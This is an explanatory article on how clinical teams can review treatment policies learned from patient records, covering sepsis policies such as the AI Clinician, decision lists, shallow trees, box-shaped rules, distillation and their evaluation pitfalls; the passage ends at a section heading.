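# Clinical review of treatment policies learned from patient records: what readable rules let medical teams check

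## What a learned treatment policy is and what clinicians are asked to review

A treatment policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state, meaning the recorded facts about a patient that the rule uses to make the decision. Hospitals already use such rules in the form of protocols and guidelines written by committees. An algorithm produces a learned policy from the records of thousands of earlier patients, including their treatments and outcomes, by choosing the rule with the best expected results. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose effects may appear only days later. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, found 46 studies from 2014 to 2024 that met their criteria, concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology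 and behavioural health, with a sharp rise after 2020.

Most AI models in intensive care are still in development or validation, according to *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026. Reviewers therefore usually have to judge a policy before anyone has tried it, using only the policy and old patient records. A team can read through a policy that fits on a page, which isn't possible with a large neural network. Whether this reading protects patients depends on what errors such policies contain and how well clinicians can spot them.

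### Low blood pressure in sepsis as a decision problem

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors raise it mainly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that tighten the blood vessels. If fluids alone cannot keep blood pressure up, the patient has septic shock. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020, *Artificial intelligence in health care*).

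Guidelines cover the first hours of sepsis treatment fairly well. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guideline (2026) suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the pressure stays low. It recommends an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. Its panel rates the evidence for the fluid volume as low and for the order of the two treatments as very low. After that first dose, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy. The CLOVERS and CLASSIC trials found no significant difference in mortality between restrictive and comparison strategies, and *Sepsis*, a review from October 2026, concludes that doctors should fit fluids to the individual. Learned policies are meant to help with the decisions this leaves to doctors, such as how to treat a patient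 whose pressure is still 58 mm Hg after six hours.

Researchers have to write the problem in a fixed form before an algorithm can work on it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) did this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* for 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, dividing their stays into four-hour blocks. One such patient might be a 70-year-old woman with a blood pressure of 58 after two litres of fluid. Her *state* is what the record holds about her in this block, including her age, blood pressure, blood tests and treatment so far. The *action* is the pair of doses she gets over the next four hours. The researchers sorted each of the two treatments into five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses doctors had prescribed, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. Four hours later she is in a new state and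 the doses are chosen again, up to about 20 times.

The *outcome* is what finally happens to her, here whether she dies within 90 days. The *reward* is the number that researchers attach to it. In this set-up the reward $r_t$ is zero at every step until the last one, where it is positive if she survives and negative if she dies. Her total is

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t$$

and the value of a policy is the average of $R$ over all patients if doctors followed that policy. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest value.

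People choose the reward, and that choice is partly clinical. A reward for blood pressure favours treatments that improve the reading, which can be associated with worse survival later. A reward for survival alone omits disability among the survivors, and Frommeyer and colleagues also list tolerability, cost and quality of life among its omissions. People also choose what the state includes. For a patient on vasopressors, it might include the last dose, the total dose so far or every dose separately, and the algorithm treats the chosen state as a sufficient summary of her history.

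### The AI Clinician

The best-known learned policy is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls it the most prominent attempt to improve sepsis treatment with past patient records. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues describe it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They learned the policy from 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital and described each four-hour block with 48 variables. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became one patient state. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, as in the example above.

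The team counted how often patients in each state who received each dose combination moved to each of the other states, were discharged or died. The algorithm used these frequencies to calculate which combination gave the highest expected reward in each state, with +100 for survival and −100 for death. The team left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, to limit the policy to treatments that doctors had used.

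They then compared the policy with what doctors had done in 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while doctors had given them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to the recommended ones. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since patients who got other doses may already have differed in other ways.

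Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to criticism of the paper in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, calling the system a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions had matched the recommended one. That supports their point that the policy stays close to real care, though in the other 237 states doctors made the recommended decision at most 5% of the time. Habli and colleagues worry that, because this kind of model uses only the current state, its advice can jump from one block to the next in a way that no doctor would choose. A later registry entry, Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, describes a study in which the system runs in real time in intensive care, with 64 participants, some of them doctors and some patients.

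### Why the policies come from old records

Two treatment policies can be compared by randomly assigning patients to them, but Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, points out that such trials are often too expensive and too slow. They also mostly measure average effects. Learning what works for each kind of patient would require enough patients of every kind on every treatment, which *From algorithms to action* describes as infeasible. It is also ethically difficult to test a policy on patients without some prior evidence that it beats current practice.

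Observational data, the records of ordinary care, are comparatively cheap and plentiful. But clinicians, not chance, decided who got which treatment. The records therefore show current practice (called the behaviour policy) and its results, but give only indirect evidence of what another policy would have done. In the simplest case of confounding, sicker patients get more treatment and also die more often. Without a good measure of how sick they were, an algorithm can wrongly attribute their deaths to the treatment.

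Recommending a treatment differs from predicting a risk for the same reason. A risk model estimates what will happen to a patient under care as it was. Recommending a treatment requires estimating what would happen under each option, and even a very good risk model can be a bad guide to that. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A cancer centre has been giving radiotherapy to all patients at the end of life and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. This withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it.

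Suppose 70% of patients with slow tumours survive six months with or without the therapy, while 40% of those with fast tumours survive with it and 20% without it. The model correctly ranks the fast-tumour patients as the worse risk. The centre stops treating them, their survival falls from 40% to 20%, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 50. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, so anyone who monitored only its accuracy would call the project a success.

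### Rules that people can read and rules that they cannot

A sparse rule uses few variables and few conditions, so that a person can read all of it. "If mean arterial pressure is below 65 and the patient has already had 30 mL/kg of fluid, start a vasopressor" would be one line of such a rule. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, ties the value of sparsity to the limits of attention, since people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and adds that a sparse model shows how its variables act jointly. A black-box policy is too complex for anyone to follow. (Rudin also uses the term for models that a company keeps secret.)

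An after-the-fact explanation is a separate account of what a black box does, such as a ranking of influential variables or a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, and the user does not know where it is wrong. The explanation can also reach the same answers using different variables. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model could imitate it well with a rule about race, even though the original does not use race.

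The AI Clinician's policy is a printable table of 750 rows, but each row stands for a cluster in 48 dimensions. A doctor who looked up a row would learn very little about which patients belong there, so the policy is a black box to its readers. Komorowski and colleagues ranked the variables that best predicted when the policy would recommend each drug, but later agreed that this ranking does not explain the advice for an individual patient.

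Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the data are structured and the variables meaningful, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. Her main examples are predictions that can be checked against what later happens, such as predictions of rearrest or of failures in New York's electrical grid. Treatment policies can't be checked this way, because nobody observes how the same patient would have done on the other treatment. It is reasonable to expect readable policies to perform about as well as complex ones too, but this still has to be tested for each policy.

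### Before use and at the bedside

Clinicians can review a learned policy at two points. In a pre-use review, a clinical team examines the whole policy before it affects any patient. The team has time, can ask for more data and can send the policy back. In a bedside review, one clinician judges a single recommendation for the patient in front of them.

Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma at the bedside, where the doctor either works out the best treatment independently, in which case the system adds little, or accepts its advice blindly. The decision is harder when the policy is meant to improve on usual care, because its advice must then sometimes look odd. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* calls this the problem of a "mysterious oracle", in which the doctor has to tell new and better advice from harmful advice, possibly without any explanation.

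The dilemma may be somewhat overstated. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave written sepsis cases to 228 US critical care physicians, who spent a median of 106 seconds on each. The advice came from a learned policy that estimates the risk of death under twelve treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. Physicians who saw this single recommendation chose a treatment that an expert panel had rated optimal 56.3% of the time. Had they always followed the advice, the figure would have been 31.8%. Many adjusted a weak recommendation into a better plan. However, physicians without any advice reached 47.1%, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

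In the same study, the policy scored better than the original clinicians overall across 6,928 past patients, but the advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal values in several organ systems. No doctor could have found this at a bedside, because it requires looking at the whole policy and many patients. But a bedside doctor can see things that the record omits. Fluid lost through sweat and breath is never recorded, so a policy may call for more fluid when, as Habli and colleagues put it, anyone can see that the patient is waterlogged.

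### The case for readable policies

The hope behind readable policies is that they make pre-use review a real safeguard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, make the fullest attempt at it for low blood pressure. Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and it needs all of them:

1. A clinical team can read a short rule whole.
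2. Clinicians who read it recognise its errors.
3. The errors that matter for patients are of a kind that a reader can recognise.
4. What the readers find changes what the hospital uses.

Even a short treatment policy can be hard to read. Zhang and colleagues reduced 102,844 time points to 19 situations in which doctors disagreed, with four treatment options in each, and they show the entire policy in a single chart. But each situation is a cluster of similar patients, grouped using 123 variables, so the reader has to study a table of averages to know which patients a recommendation applies to.

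Gottesman and colleagues report an error that any intensive-care doctor would question. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment, which almost nobody had tried, as better. Similarly, two of the three policies that Zhang and colleagues learned recommended no treatment for the patients with the lowest blood pressure. The team suggested that these patients were perhaps beyond saving, so treatment made little difference, and rightly marked the question for further study. But the recommendation looks much like Gottesman's artefact, and a less careful team might have accepted it because a plausible explanation was available.

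Reviewers may be unable to detect some errors by reading a policy. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same sepsis patients into 100 clusters five times, changing only the random starting point, and learned a policy each time. The later four policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices, yet each of the five could look sensible to a reader who saw it alone.

Zhang and colleagues also have some evidence that review changes the policy. Clinicians' comments led them to add variables and restrict the analysis to patients with a pressure below 65. The estimated advantage of their survival-based policy over current practice then rose from 0.15 to 0.37 on their scoring scale. That estimate comes from old records, and the team was revising its own research model, which is much easier than persuading a hospital to drop a system it has already bought.

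## Putting the policy into a form that a team can read

The 19 situations in the blood pressure policy are clusters of similar patients. Other formats define patient groups by conditions on a few variables, such as "age above 50". The format determines what the team can check. Most of the formats below put the whole policy on a page or two, but one shows only the patients behind a single recommendation.

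### Lists of if-then statements

A decision list is a series of if-then statements that a clinician reads from the top until one applies. Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015), in *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, learned one from a randomised trial in chronic depression, which had compared the drug nefazodone, psychotherapy and a combination of both. Their algorithm could choose among 50 variables for 647 patients, and its list uses four:

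1. If the somatic anxiety score is above 1 and the retardation score (slowed thinking and speech) is above 2, give nefazodone.
2. Otherwise, if the Hamilton anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

A psychiatrist can question each line of the rule. Zhang, Laber and colleagues suggest that the second line makes sense because psychotherapy is a main treatment for anxiety and nefazodone is associated with sleep problems, so very anxious patients who sleep badly may do best without the drug. They offered this explanation after the algorithm had chosen the rule. It makes the line plausible, but they might have found an equally good explanation for a different line.

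Each condition compares at most two variables with a threshold. The team preferred thresholds to weighted sums because clinicians use thresholds more often. Developers can also limit the thresholds to values from clinical guidelines and forbid statements that cover very few patients. A review team can ask for both restrictions before the algorithm runs.

The order of the lines matters. A patient with severe anxiety and poor sleep who also meets the first condition gets the drug, although the second line on its own suggests psychotherapy. To understand a line, readers therefore have to remember every condition above it. The last line is the hardest to picture, since it covers everyone who met none of the conditions. But the order also saves measurements, because nobody has to assess the sleep of a patient whom the first line already covers. This is useful when a test is expensive or burdensome.

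The algorithm first tries every list with a single condition and keeps the best. It then adds one statement at a time and stops when the estimated gain no longer clearly exceeds its statistical error or when the list reaches ten statements. Because it mostly keeps earlier statements unchanged, it can miss a better list of the same length.

Many illnesses need a series of decisions, and Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, extended the method to them with one list for each stage of treatment. The algorithm starts at the last stage and works backwards. At each stage it fits a flexible model $\hat Q(x,a)$ of the expected outcome for a patient with record $x$ on treatment $a$. The model's own favourite treatment for each patient, $\hat\pi^Q(x)$, makes up a complex policy. The algorithm then replaces part of that policy with a statement "if the patient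 is in group $R$, give $a$", and chooses the statement that gives up the least. Across $n$ patients the loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,x_i\in R}\left[\hat Q\big(x_i,\hat\pi^Q(x_i)\big)-\hat Q(x_i,a)\right]$$

which the paper calls the price paid for interpretability. Suppose a statement covers 40 of 100 patients and the complex policy agrees with it for 30 of them. If the model expects the other ten to do 5 points better on another treatment, the price is 10 × 5 / 100 = 0.5 points per patient. The algorithm also favours statements that cover many patients and use few variables.

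A list that closely matches the flexible model will usually repeat the model's mistakes about a treatment. Reviewing the lists for several stages takes more work than their length suggests, because the algorithm chose each early list on the assumption that doctors would follow the later ones.

### Shallow treatment trees

A treatment tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the patient. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, a group of patients who all get the same recommendation. In a tree of depth $k$, each patient reaches a leaf after at most $k$ questions. The tree has at most $2^k$ leaves, which means at most four at depth two and eight at depth three. Reviewers can check the leaves one at a time because each has its own short path of questions and answers.

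To learn a tree, the algorithm chooses, among all trees of depth $k$, the one that maximises the average estimated reward of the treatments it assigns:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_k}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\Gamma_i\big(\pi(X_i)\big)$$

Here $\Pi_k$ is the set of trees of depth $k$, $X_i$ is the record of patient $i$, and $\hat\Gamma_i(a)$ is a score for how well that patient would do on treatment $a$. The algorithm needs estimated scores because the records show each patient's outcome on only one treatment. A common choice is the doubly robust score, which Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, use for the trees in their comparisons:

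$$\hat\Gamma_i(a)=\hat\mu_a(X_i)+\frac{\mathbf 1\{A_i=a\}}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\,\big(Y_i-\hat\mu_a(X_i)\big)$$

The first term, $\hat\mu_a(X_i)$, is a model's prediction of the outcome on treatment $a$. The second term corrects that prediction, but only for patients who received $a$. It is the gap between their real outcome $Y_i$ and the prediction, divided by $\hat e_a(X_i)$, the estimated probability that such a patient gets $a$. Patients who got an unusual treatment therefore count for more, since they also represent similar patients who did not get it.

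For example, suppose a model predicts 60% survival on a vasopressor for a certain kind of patient, and doctors give the drug to 25 out of 100 of them. The 75 untreated patients each score 0.6. A treated patient who survives scores 0.6 + 0.4/0.25 = 2.2, and one who dies scores 0.6 − 0.6/0.25 = −1.8. Neither 2.2 nor −1.8 makes sense as one patient's chance of survival. But if 20 of the 25 treated patients survive, the average score over all 100 patients is 0.8, which matches the survival rate among the treated patients and corrects the model's 60%.

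The score is called "doubly robust" because it uses two models, one for outcomes and one for treatment probabilities, and with enough data its average is correct if either model is correct. A randomised trial ensures this protection because its design fixes the treatment probabilities. With hospital records, both models can be wrong, and the guarantee fails if doctors acted on something important that the record omits. When a treatment is rare, the score also divides by a small probability, so a few patients can determine the recommendation in a leaf.

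The search for the tree can also go wrong. Many algorithms choose one question at a time and never revise it. Suppose a drug helps patients who have exactly one of two conditions and harms everyone else. If the four possible combinations are equally common, the drug helps half the patients with either condition and half of those without it. A question about one condition therefore looks useless on its own, and such an algorithm may never find the rule that combines both. An algorithm that builds the whole tree at once can find that rule, but it can also fit chance patterns. In a simulation by Tschernutter and colleagues, trees built this way overfitted, and extra depth did not improve them.

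### Box-shaped rules

Tschernutter and colleagues propose writing the policy as a set of boxes instead. Each box sets a lower and an upper limit for every variable, and a patient is inside it if they fall within all the limits. Patients inside at least one box get one treatment, and everyone else gets the other. The order of the boxes doesn't matter, unlike the order of the lines in a decision list, so a reviewer can check each box separately.

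The team learned such a policy from 1,056 patients in an HIV trial that had randomly assigned them to zidovudine alone or zidovudine with zalcitabine. The algorithm used 12 variables and up to five boxes. One box covers patients aged 13 to 62 who weigh between 47.8 and 87.09 kg and meet further conditions. The 87.09 kg limit, which looks strange to a clinician, has no physiological meaning. It is one patient's weight, because the algorithm considers only boxes whose edges are values from patients in the data.

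No box can extend beyond the oldest or heaviest patient in the data, so anyone outside that range falls into the "everyone else" group and gets the default treatment, whether or not it suits them. Reviewers should ask whether the default is safe for patients unlike any in the trial.

The format can approximate any policy if it has enough boxes. In a simulation where the better treatment depended on four variables at once, boxes did better than decision lists and trees, and with more boxes they matched a neural network. In an easier simulation with only two relevant variables, decision lists did better than boxes. The flexibility also gives the team more to read, since five boxes over 12 variables can contain up to 120 limits.

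Tschernutter and colleagues asked ten practitioners, most of them doctors, to rate three formats from 0 (black box) to 10 (fully transparent). The average ratings were 8.2 for a decision tree, 7.0 for the boxes and 5.6 for a weighted sum of variables. Eight of the ten rated the tree above the boxes, and nine said they would consider using recommendations in the box format. In the questionnaire, the team told respondents that the boxes were its new system and that the older formats had no guarantee of accuracy, which makes the preference for trees more convincing.

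The survey measured whether the ten practitioners liked a format and felt they understood it, but did not test whether they could spot an error planted in a policy. People can find a tree clear and still miss a dangerous leaf, so a team should not cite such ratings as evidence that its review works.

### Recommendations from similar patients

Developers can also make a policy readable through examples. For each patient, they find similar patients in the records and recommend what worked for them. *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Parikh, Lanners and colleagues, 2024) does this for 995 critically ill patients with seizures or similar abnormal brain activity. The drugs for this activity have serious side effects, and there is no evidence-based guideline for how much to give. The study covers two of them: the sedative propofol, given as a continuous infusion,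 and levetiracetam, given every 12 hours. The outcome was poor function at discharge, which assessors judged from hospital notes without knowing the patient's brain recordings or drugs.

The method has three stages. In the first, the team fitted a pharmacological model to each patient's brain recordings and doses. The model estimates, for example, how fast the drug leaves the body and what dose halves the abnormal activity. The team also used a template based on hospital protocols to work out which dosing policy each patient's doctors seemed to be following. For propofol, the template sets the dose from the abnormal activity over the past one, six and twelve hours.

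The second stage matches patients. The team used part of the data to learn which characteristics best predict the outcome, and gave these more weight when judging how similar two patients are. Clinicians can read the weights and object to them. In the third stage, the algorithm takes a weighted average of the dosing policies that the matched patients' doctors followed, using only those that went with good outcomes. The result always lies within the range of the matched patients' policies, which protects against extreme doses and is the main sense in which the method is "safe".

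Parikh and colleagues estimate that these individual policies would have lowered the probability of a poor outcome by 23.6 percentage points on average (± 1.9). The estimated fall was 35.9 points for patients whose brains had been deprived of oxygen. Among the most severely ill, the estimated rate of poor outcomes fell from 73% to 36%, and among the least ill from 17% to 6%. The policies generally recommended less propofol for mild abnormal activity. When the activity was severe, they recommended slightly more, except for the sickest patients. For patients with dementia and sustained activity, they recommended 4.2 mg/kg less levetiracetam than doctors had given.

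These are very large effects for changes in dose, and a reviewer should be cautious about them. Nobody treated a patient according to the recommended policies, so both sides of the comparison are model estimates. They depend on assumptions that the data cannot test:

- No unrecorded factor affected both the treatment and the outcome. The team itself says that unmeasured features of the disease might violate this.
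- Doctors' dosing was already scattered around the best policy for each kind of patient. If all of them were far from it, the method could not find it.
- Doctors based doses on the last 12 hours, and the template describes their dosing well enough.

The margin of ± 1.9 does not account for the error that would arise if these assumptions fail. The estimate may also be optimistic because the method picks the policy with the lowest predicted risk and then reports that predicted risk. Parikh and colleagues say that measuring the uncertainty of individual recommendations remains an open problem. They present the results as hypotheses to test in clinical trials, which seems right.

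The method beat 49 others in simulations designed to resemble the seizure data, where some measurements were missing and doctors already dosed sensibly. Some of the other methods did as well or better when the simulated doctors dosed at random or the data were complete.

A reviewer can compare the matched patients and judge whether they really are alike, which is close to how doctors already reason from past cases. But there is no short rule to read, because every patient has a different matched group. The team also published a small tree showing which patients would gain most from the new policies, but it explains the results after the fact, and checking it does not check the doses. Reviewers who want to check a policy in this format before it is used have to work from a sample of cases.

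### Policies limited to common treatments

Developers can also start from what doctors already do. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) fit a decision tree that predicts which treatment doctors choose for each kind of patient. The simplest policy recommends the treatment that doctors chose most often in each leaf. A variant keeps the two or three most common treatments in the leaf and recommends the one whose patients did best.

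A 2025 preprint of the paper tests this on 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 11,482 with sepsis. Most arthritis patients stay on their current drug, and a single tree used many of its questions only to capture that fact. The preprint therefore uses one tree to predict whether a patient changes treatment, another to predict the new treatment, and a third for the first prescription. A rheumatologist can compare these trees with the guideline and with their own habits. The trees predicted doctors' choices somewhat better in arthritis, and slightly worse in sepsis, than a neural network that used the whole patient history.

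In arthritis, the most-common-treatment policy scored 0.7, compared with −1.1 for current practice. On the team's scale, this means an average disease activity of 9.3 instead of 11.1, where 10 separates low from moderate activity. In sepsis, the policy scored 74.1 compared with 71.6, or about 87% survival instead of 86%, and the middle half of its estimates ran from 66.8 to 82.9. So the evidence for an improvement is fairly good in arthritis and weak in sepsis. Some black-box policies scored far higher in sepsis, but so did a policy that picked treatments at random, which scored 97.9. These high scores arose because the estimates had very small effective sample sizes.

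This format largely prevents the error of recommending minimal treatment for the sickest patients, because a treatment that doctors almost never give to the patients in a leaf cannot be the most common one there. A leaf that mixes very sick patients with healthier ones could still recommend minimal treatment for all of them. The policy also cannot recommend a rare treatment that works better. If most doctors make the same mistake, it becomes a rule, and reviewers who share the habit will probably agree with it. The variant that uses outcomes can depart further from usual practice, but Matsson and colleagues warn that unrecorded differences between patients may inflate its estimated value.

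### Trees that imitate a black box

Distillation means training a complex policy, then fitting a simple rule to imitate it. Lan, Yu and Charles (2025), in *From Black Box to Bedside*, trained neural networks on intensive-care records of sepsis patients and distilled them into shallow trees. The trees had a fidelity of at least 0.998, a measure of how closely they reproduce the networks' recommendations. Agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 for the basic network to 0.906 for a version whose training also rewarded imitating clinicians' choices. That gain came from training the network, before distillation, so it isn't evidence that trees make a policy more acceptable.

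If fidelity is the share of identical recommendations, then 0.998 means the tree and the network differ on two of every 1,000 decisions. If these differences were spread at random, about 4% of sepsis patients with 20 decisions would get at least one recommendation from the network that differs from the tree's. But the differences may well not be random, because a shallow tree has few leaves and is more likely to miss where the network treats small, unusual groups differently. Errors can be most dangerous for these patients. High overall fidelity can hide this problem, particularly if the network gives most patients the same recommendation.

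The hospital has to use the tree itself as its policy. If the team approves the tree but the hospital runs the network, the team has reviewed a different policy and doesn't know where the two differ. Rudin raises this objection to after-the-fact explanations in general. There is little reason to keep the network when fidelity is as high as in this study, and if fidelity is low, the team learns little from the tree about the treatment patients would get. In either case, developers should estimate the value of the tree itself, since the network's results may not apply to it.

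Matching the network closely may also be the wrong goal. Some disagreements hardly matter because the two treatments are about equally good, while others lead to deaths, but a fidelity score counts them the same. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) describes a method that fits the tree to maximise total reward instead of matching the network's choices. Such a tree differs from the network by design, so approving it gives no assurance about the network. Both kinds of distilled tree can also reproduce the network's mistakes.

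### What sparsity costs

A short rule can give less benefit than a more complex policy. The table compares the decision lists of Zhang, Laber and colleagues with the best of the more complex policies they tested on the same data.

| Data | Decision list | More complex policy | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression trial, 647 patients | 12.9 (4 variables) | 11.8 (24 variables) | Symptom score, lower is better |
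| Breast cancer trial, 1,164 patients | 0.65 (2 variables) | 0.66 (5 variables) | Disease-free at three years, higher is better |
| Simulation, best policy is a list | 2.78 | 2.54 | Outcome, higher is better |
| Simulation, best policy is a weighted sum of four variables | 2.89 | 3.37 | Outcome, higher is better |

How much benefit is lost by using a short list depends on which patients actually benefit from which treatment. In the simulation where a list could express the best policy exactly, the list performed best. The next best method used a weighted sum, which cannot reproduce a policy built from separate thresholds. Where the best policy was a weighted sum, the list did clearly worse. It achieved about two thirds of the possible gain from tailoring treatment (0.89 out of 1.37), measured from the score of 2.0 for giving everyone the same treatment. With real patients, nobody knows the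 true pattern beforehand, so developers should also fit a complex policy and show the team the difference. Zhang, Laber and colleagues consider the depression list to be of high quality, but clinicians need to judge whether a loss of 1.1 points on the symptom scale is acceptable.

The method of Tschernutter and colleagues also lets clinicians state in advance how much outcome they would give up to have one rule fewer. In the HIV example, this might be an average of 25 CD4 cells (a type of immune cell) per cubic millimetre of blood. Their results suggest that extra complexity sometimes improves a policy very little. On the HIV data, a tree with a single question scored −0.0326 and a neural network −0.0340, where lower is better, though the paper gives no margins of error.

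A short rule also groups together patients who differ, and an average can hide the harm this does to some of them. For example, a drug might raise the chance of survival by 10 points for 80 of the 100 patients in a leaf and lower it by 15 points for the other 20. The average effect is +5 points, so the tree recommends the drug to all 100. One more question could identify the 20 who should not get it and raise the average gain to 8 points. The rule looks sensible because it is right for most of the patients it covers, so reviewers will notice the problem only if they know which variable is missing. In the seizure study, dementia made a large difference to the recommended dose, and a short tree for seizures could easily leave it out.

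Rules that score almost equally can also recommend different treatments. In the breast cancer trial, the list scored 0.65 and the more complex formula 0.66, but they recommended the same treatment for only 86% of patients. About 160 of the 1,164 women would get a different treatment depending on which policy the developers chose. The list's recommendations were closer to those of a 1985 rule whose variables Gail and Simon had chosen by clinical judgement, matching them for 92% of patients.

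A team that sees only the top-scoring rule may assume that the data strongly support each line of it. The team should ask for several of the top-scoring rules and look at the patients for whom these rules recommend different treatments. The records do not establish which treatment is better for these patients. The team can choose on clinical grounds, such as by preferring the rule that uses more reliable measurements, or leave the decision to the treating doctor.

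### Inputs chosen with clinicians

A short rule is of little use to reviewers who don't understand its variables. Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, tested whether inputs that clinicians recognise also lead to better policies. They used data from 281 young people with type 1 diabetes whose sensors measured glucose every five minutes. Clinicians regularly reviewed some of the patients and sent them messages, such as advice to change an insulin dose. The policy had to select which patients should get a message, and what kind, when staff had time for only a limited number. Its reward was the change over the following week in the share of glucose readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

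Two weeks of readings come to 4,032 numbers per patient, far too many to learn from directly with 281 patients. The team compared two ways of condensing them. In the black-box version, algorithms compressed the readings into a few abstract coordinates and grouped the messages by similar text. The clinician-informed version summarized the readings with measures that diabetes teams already use, such as average glucose and time below 70 mg/dL, and added facts such as age and insulin pump use. It labelled the messages by clinical content, such as whether they recommended a dose change for high or for low glucose.

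The learned policies beat a random choice of patients only when both the patient data and the messages were in the clinician-informed form. Ferstad and colleagues attribute this to the small number of patients, since clinical knowledge supplies structure that an algorithm would otherwise have to find in the data. The comparison covers one condition in one programme and uses existing records. With far more patients, policies that use the abstract coordinates might do as well. Readable inputs did not reduce performance here, though short rules sometimes do.

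A clinician can understand every input to a policy and still be unable to follow how it ranks two patients, because the model behind the ranking may combine many decision trees or several other models. Ferstad and colleagues use some models of this kind to rank patients by estimated benefit.

Clinicians also have to decide how much of a patient's past the rule should use. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, compared ways of summarising it across four series of treatment decisions. In the later work, Matsson and colleagues concluded from that comparison that the current measurements, the last treatment and its result, and a few simple summaries of earlier events seem to be enough. A tree can include all of these as questions in words that a doctor would use.

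## Reading the rule and running it on test cases

Once a policy is written in a short format, the team can read it line by line. The team can also run the policy on test cases of patients for whom certain treatments would be dangerous, a check that also works for black-box policies.

### Five questions for each line

A reader takes one line of a list, one leaf of a tree or one group of similar patients at a time and asks:

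1. Which patients fall under it?
2. Does the direction of the advice make clinical sense?
3. What is missing that a doctor would want to know?
4. Is the action available, and is it permitted for these patients?
5. What happens to patients just either side of each threshold?

A learned policy might include the rule "if mean arterial pressure is below 65 and the patient has already had 30 mL/kg of fluid, start a vasopressor". To understand which patients this covers, the team needs to know how many patients in the records met both conditions, how ill they were and how many died. The team should also read a few of their charts, because averages can hide differences between patients. For example, lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, and a group with an average lactate of 3 mmol/L may consist of patients who are all near 3, or of mildly ill patients at 1 and very ill ones at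 5.

The direction of this line makes sense, since fluid has not been enough and the drug raises blood pressure. Reviewers should write down the treatment they expect before they look at the recommendation, because they can easily find a plausible reason for almost any advice once they have seen it.

The line does not include the cause of the low blood pressure. A patient who is bleeding needs blood and perhaps surgery, while one whose pressure fell after a sedative may only need a lower dose. A general ward may be unable to monitor a patient on vasopressors closely enough, and a patient who has chosen comfort care should not get them. The right treatment may also be missing from the options the algorithm could choose from.

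Patients at 64 and 66 mm Hg are nearly identical, but only the first gets the drug. That can be acceptable, since guidelines have cut-offs too. But a threshold in a learned rule may only mark the point at which doctors in the records changed their treatment. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found such points in intensive-care records spanning three decades at one hospital system. The risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above the normal range, then fell from 150 mEq/L. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145, although their condition was more dangerous. Above 150, doctors were more likely to give water and electrolytes, which probably explains the drop. An algorithm that learned from these records could rate very high sodium as fairly safe. For each threshold, the team should ask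 how doctors were already treating patients differently on either side.

### The asthma rule

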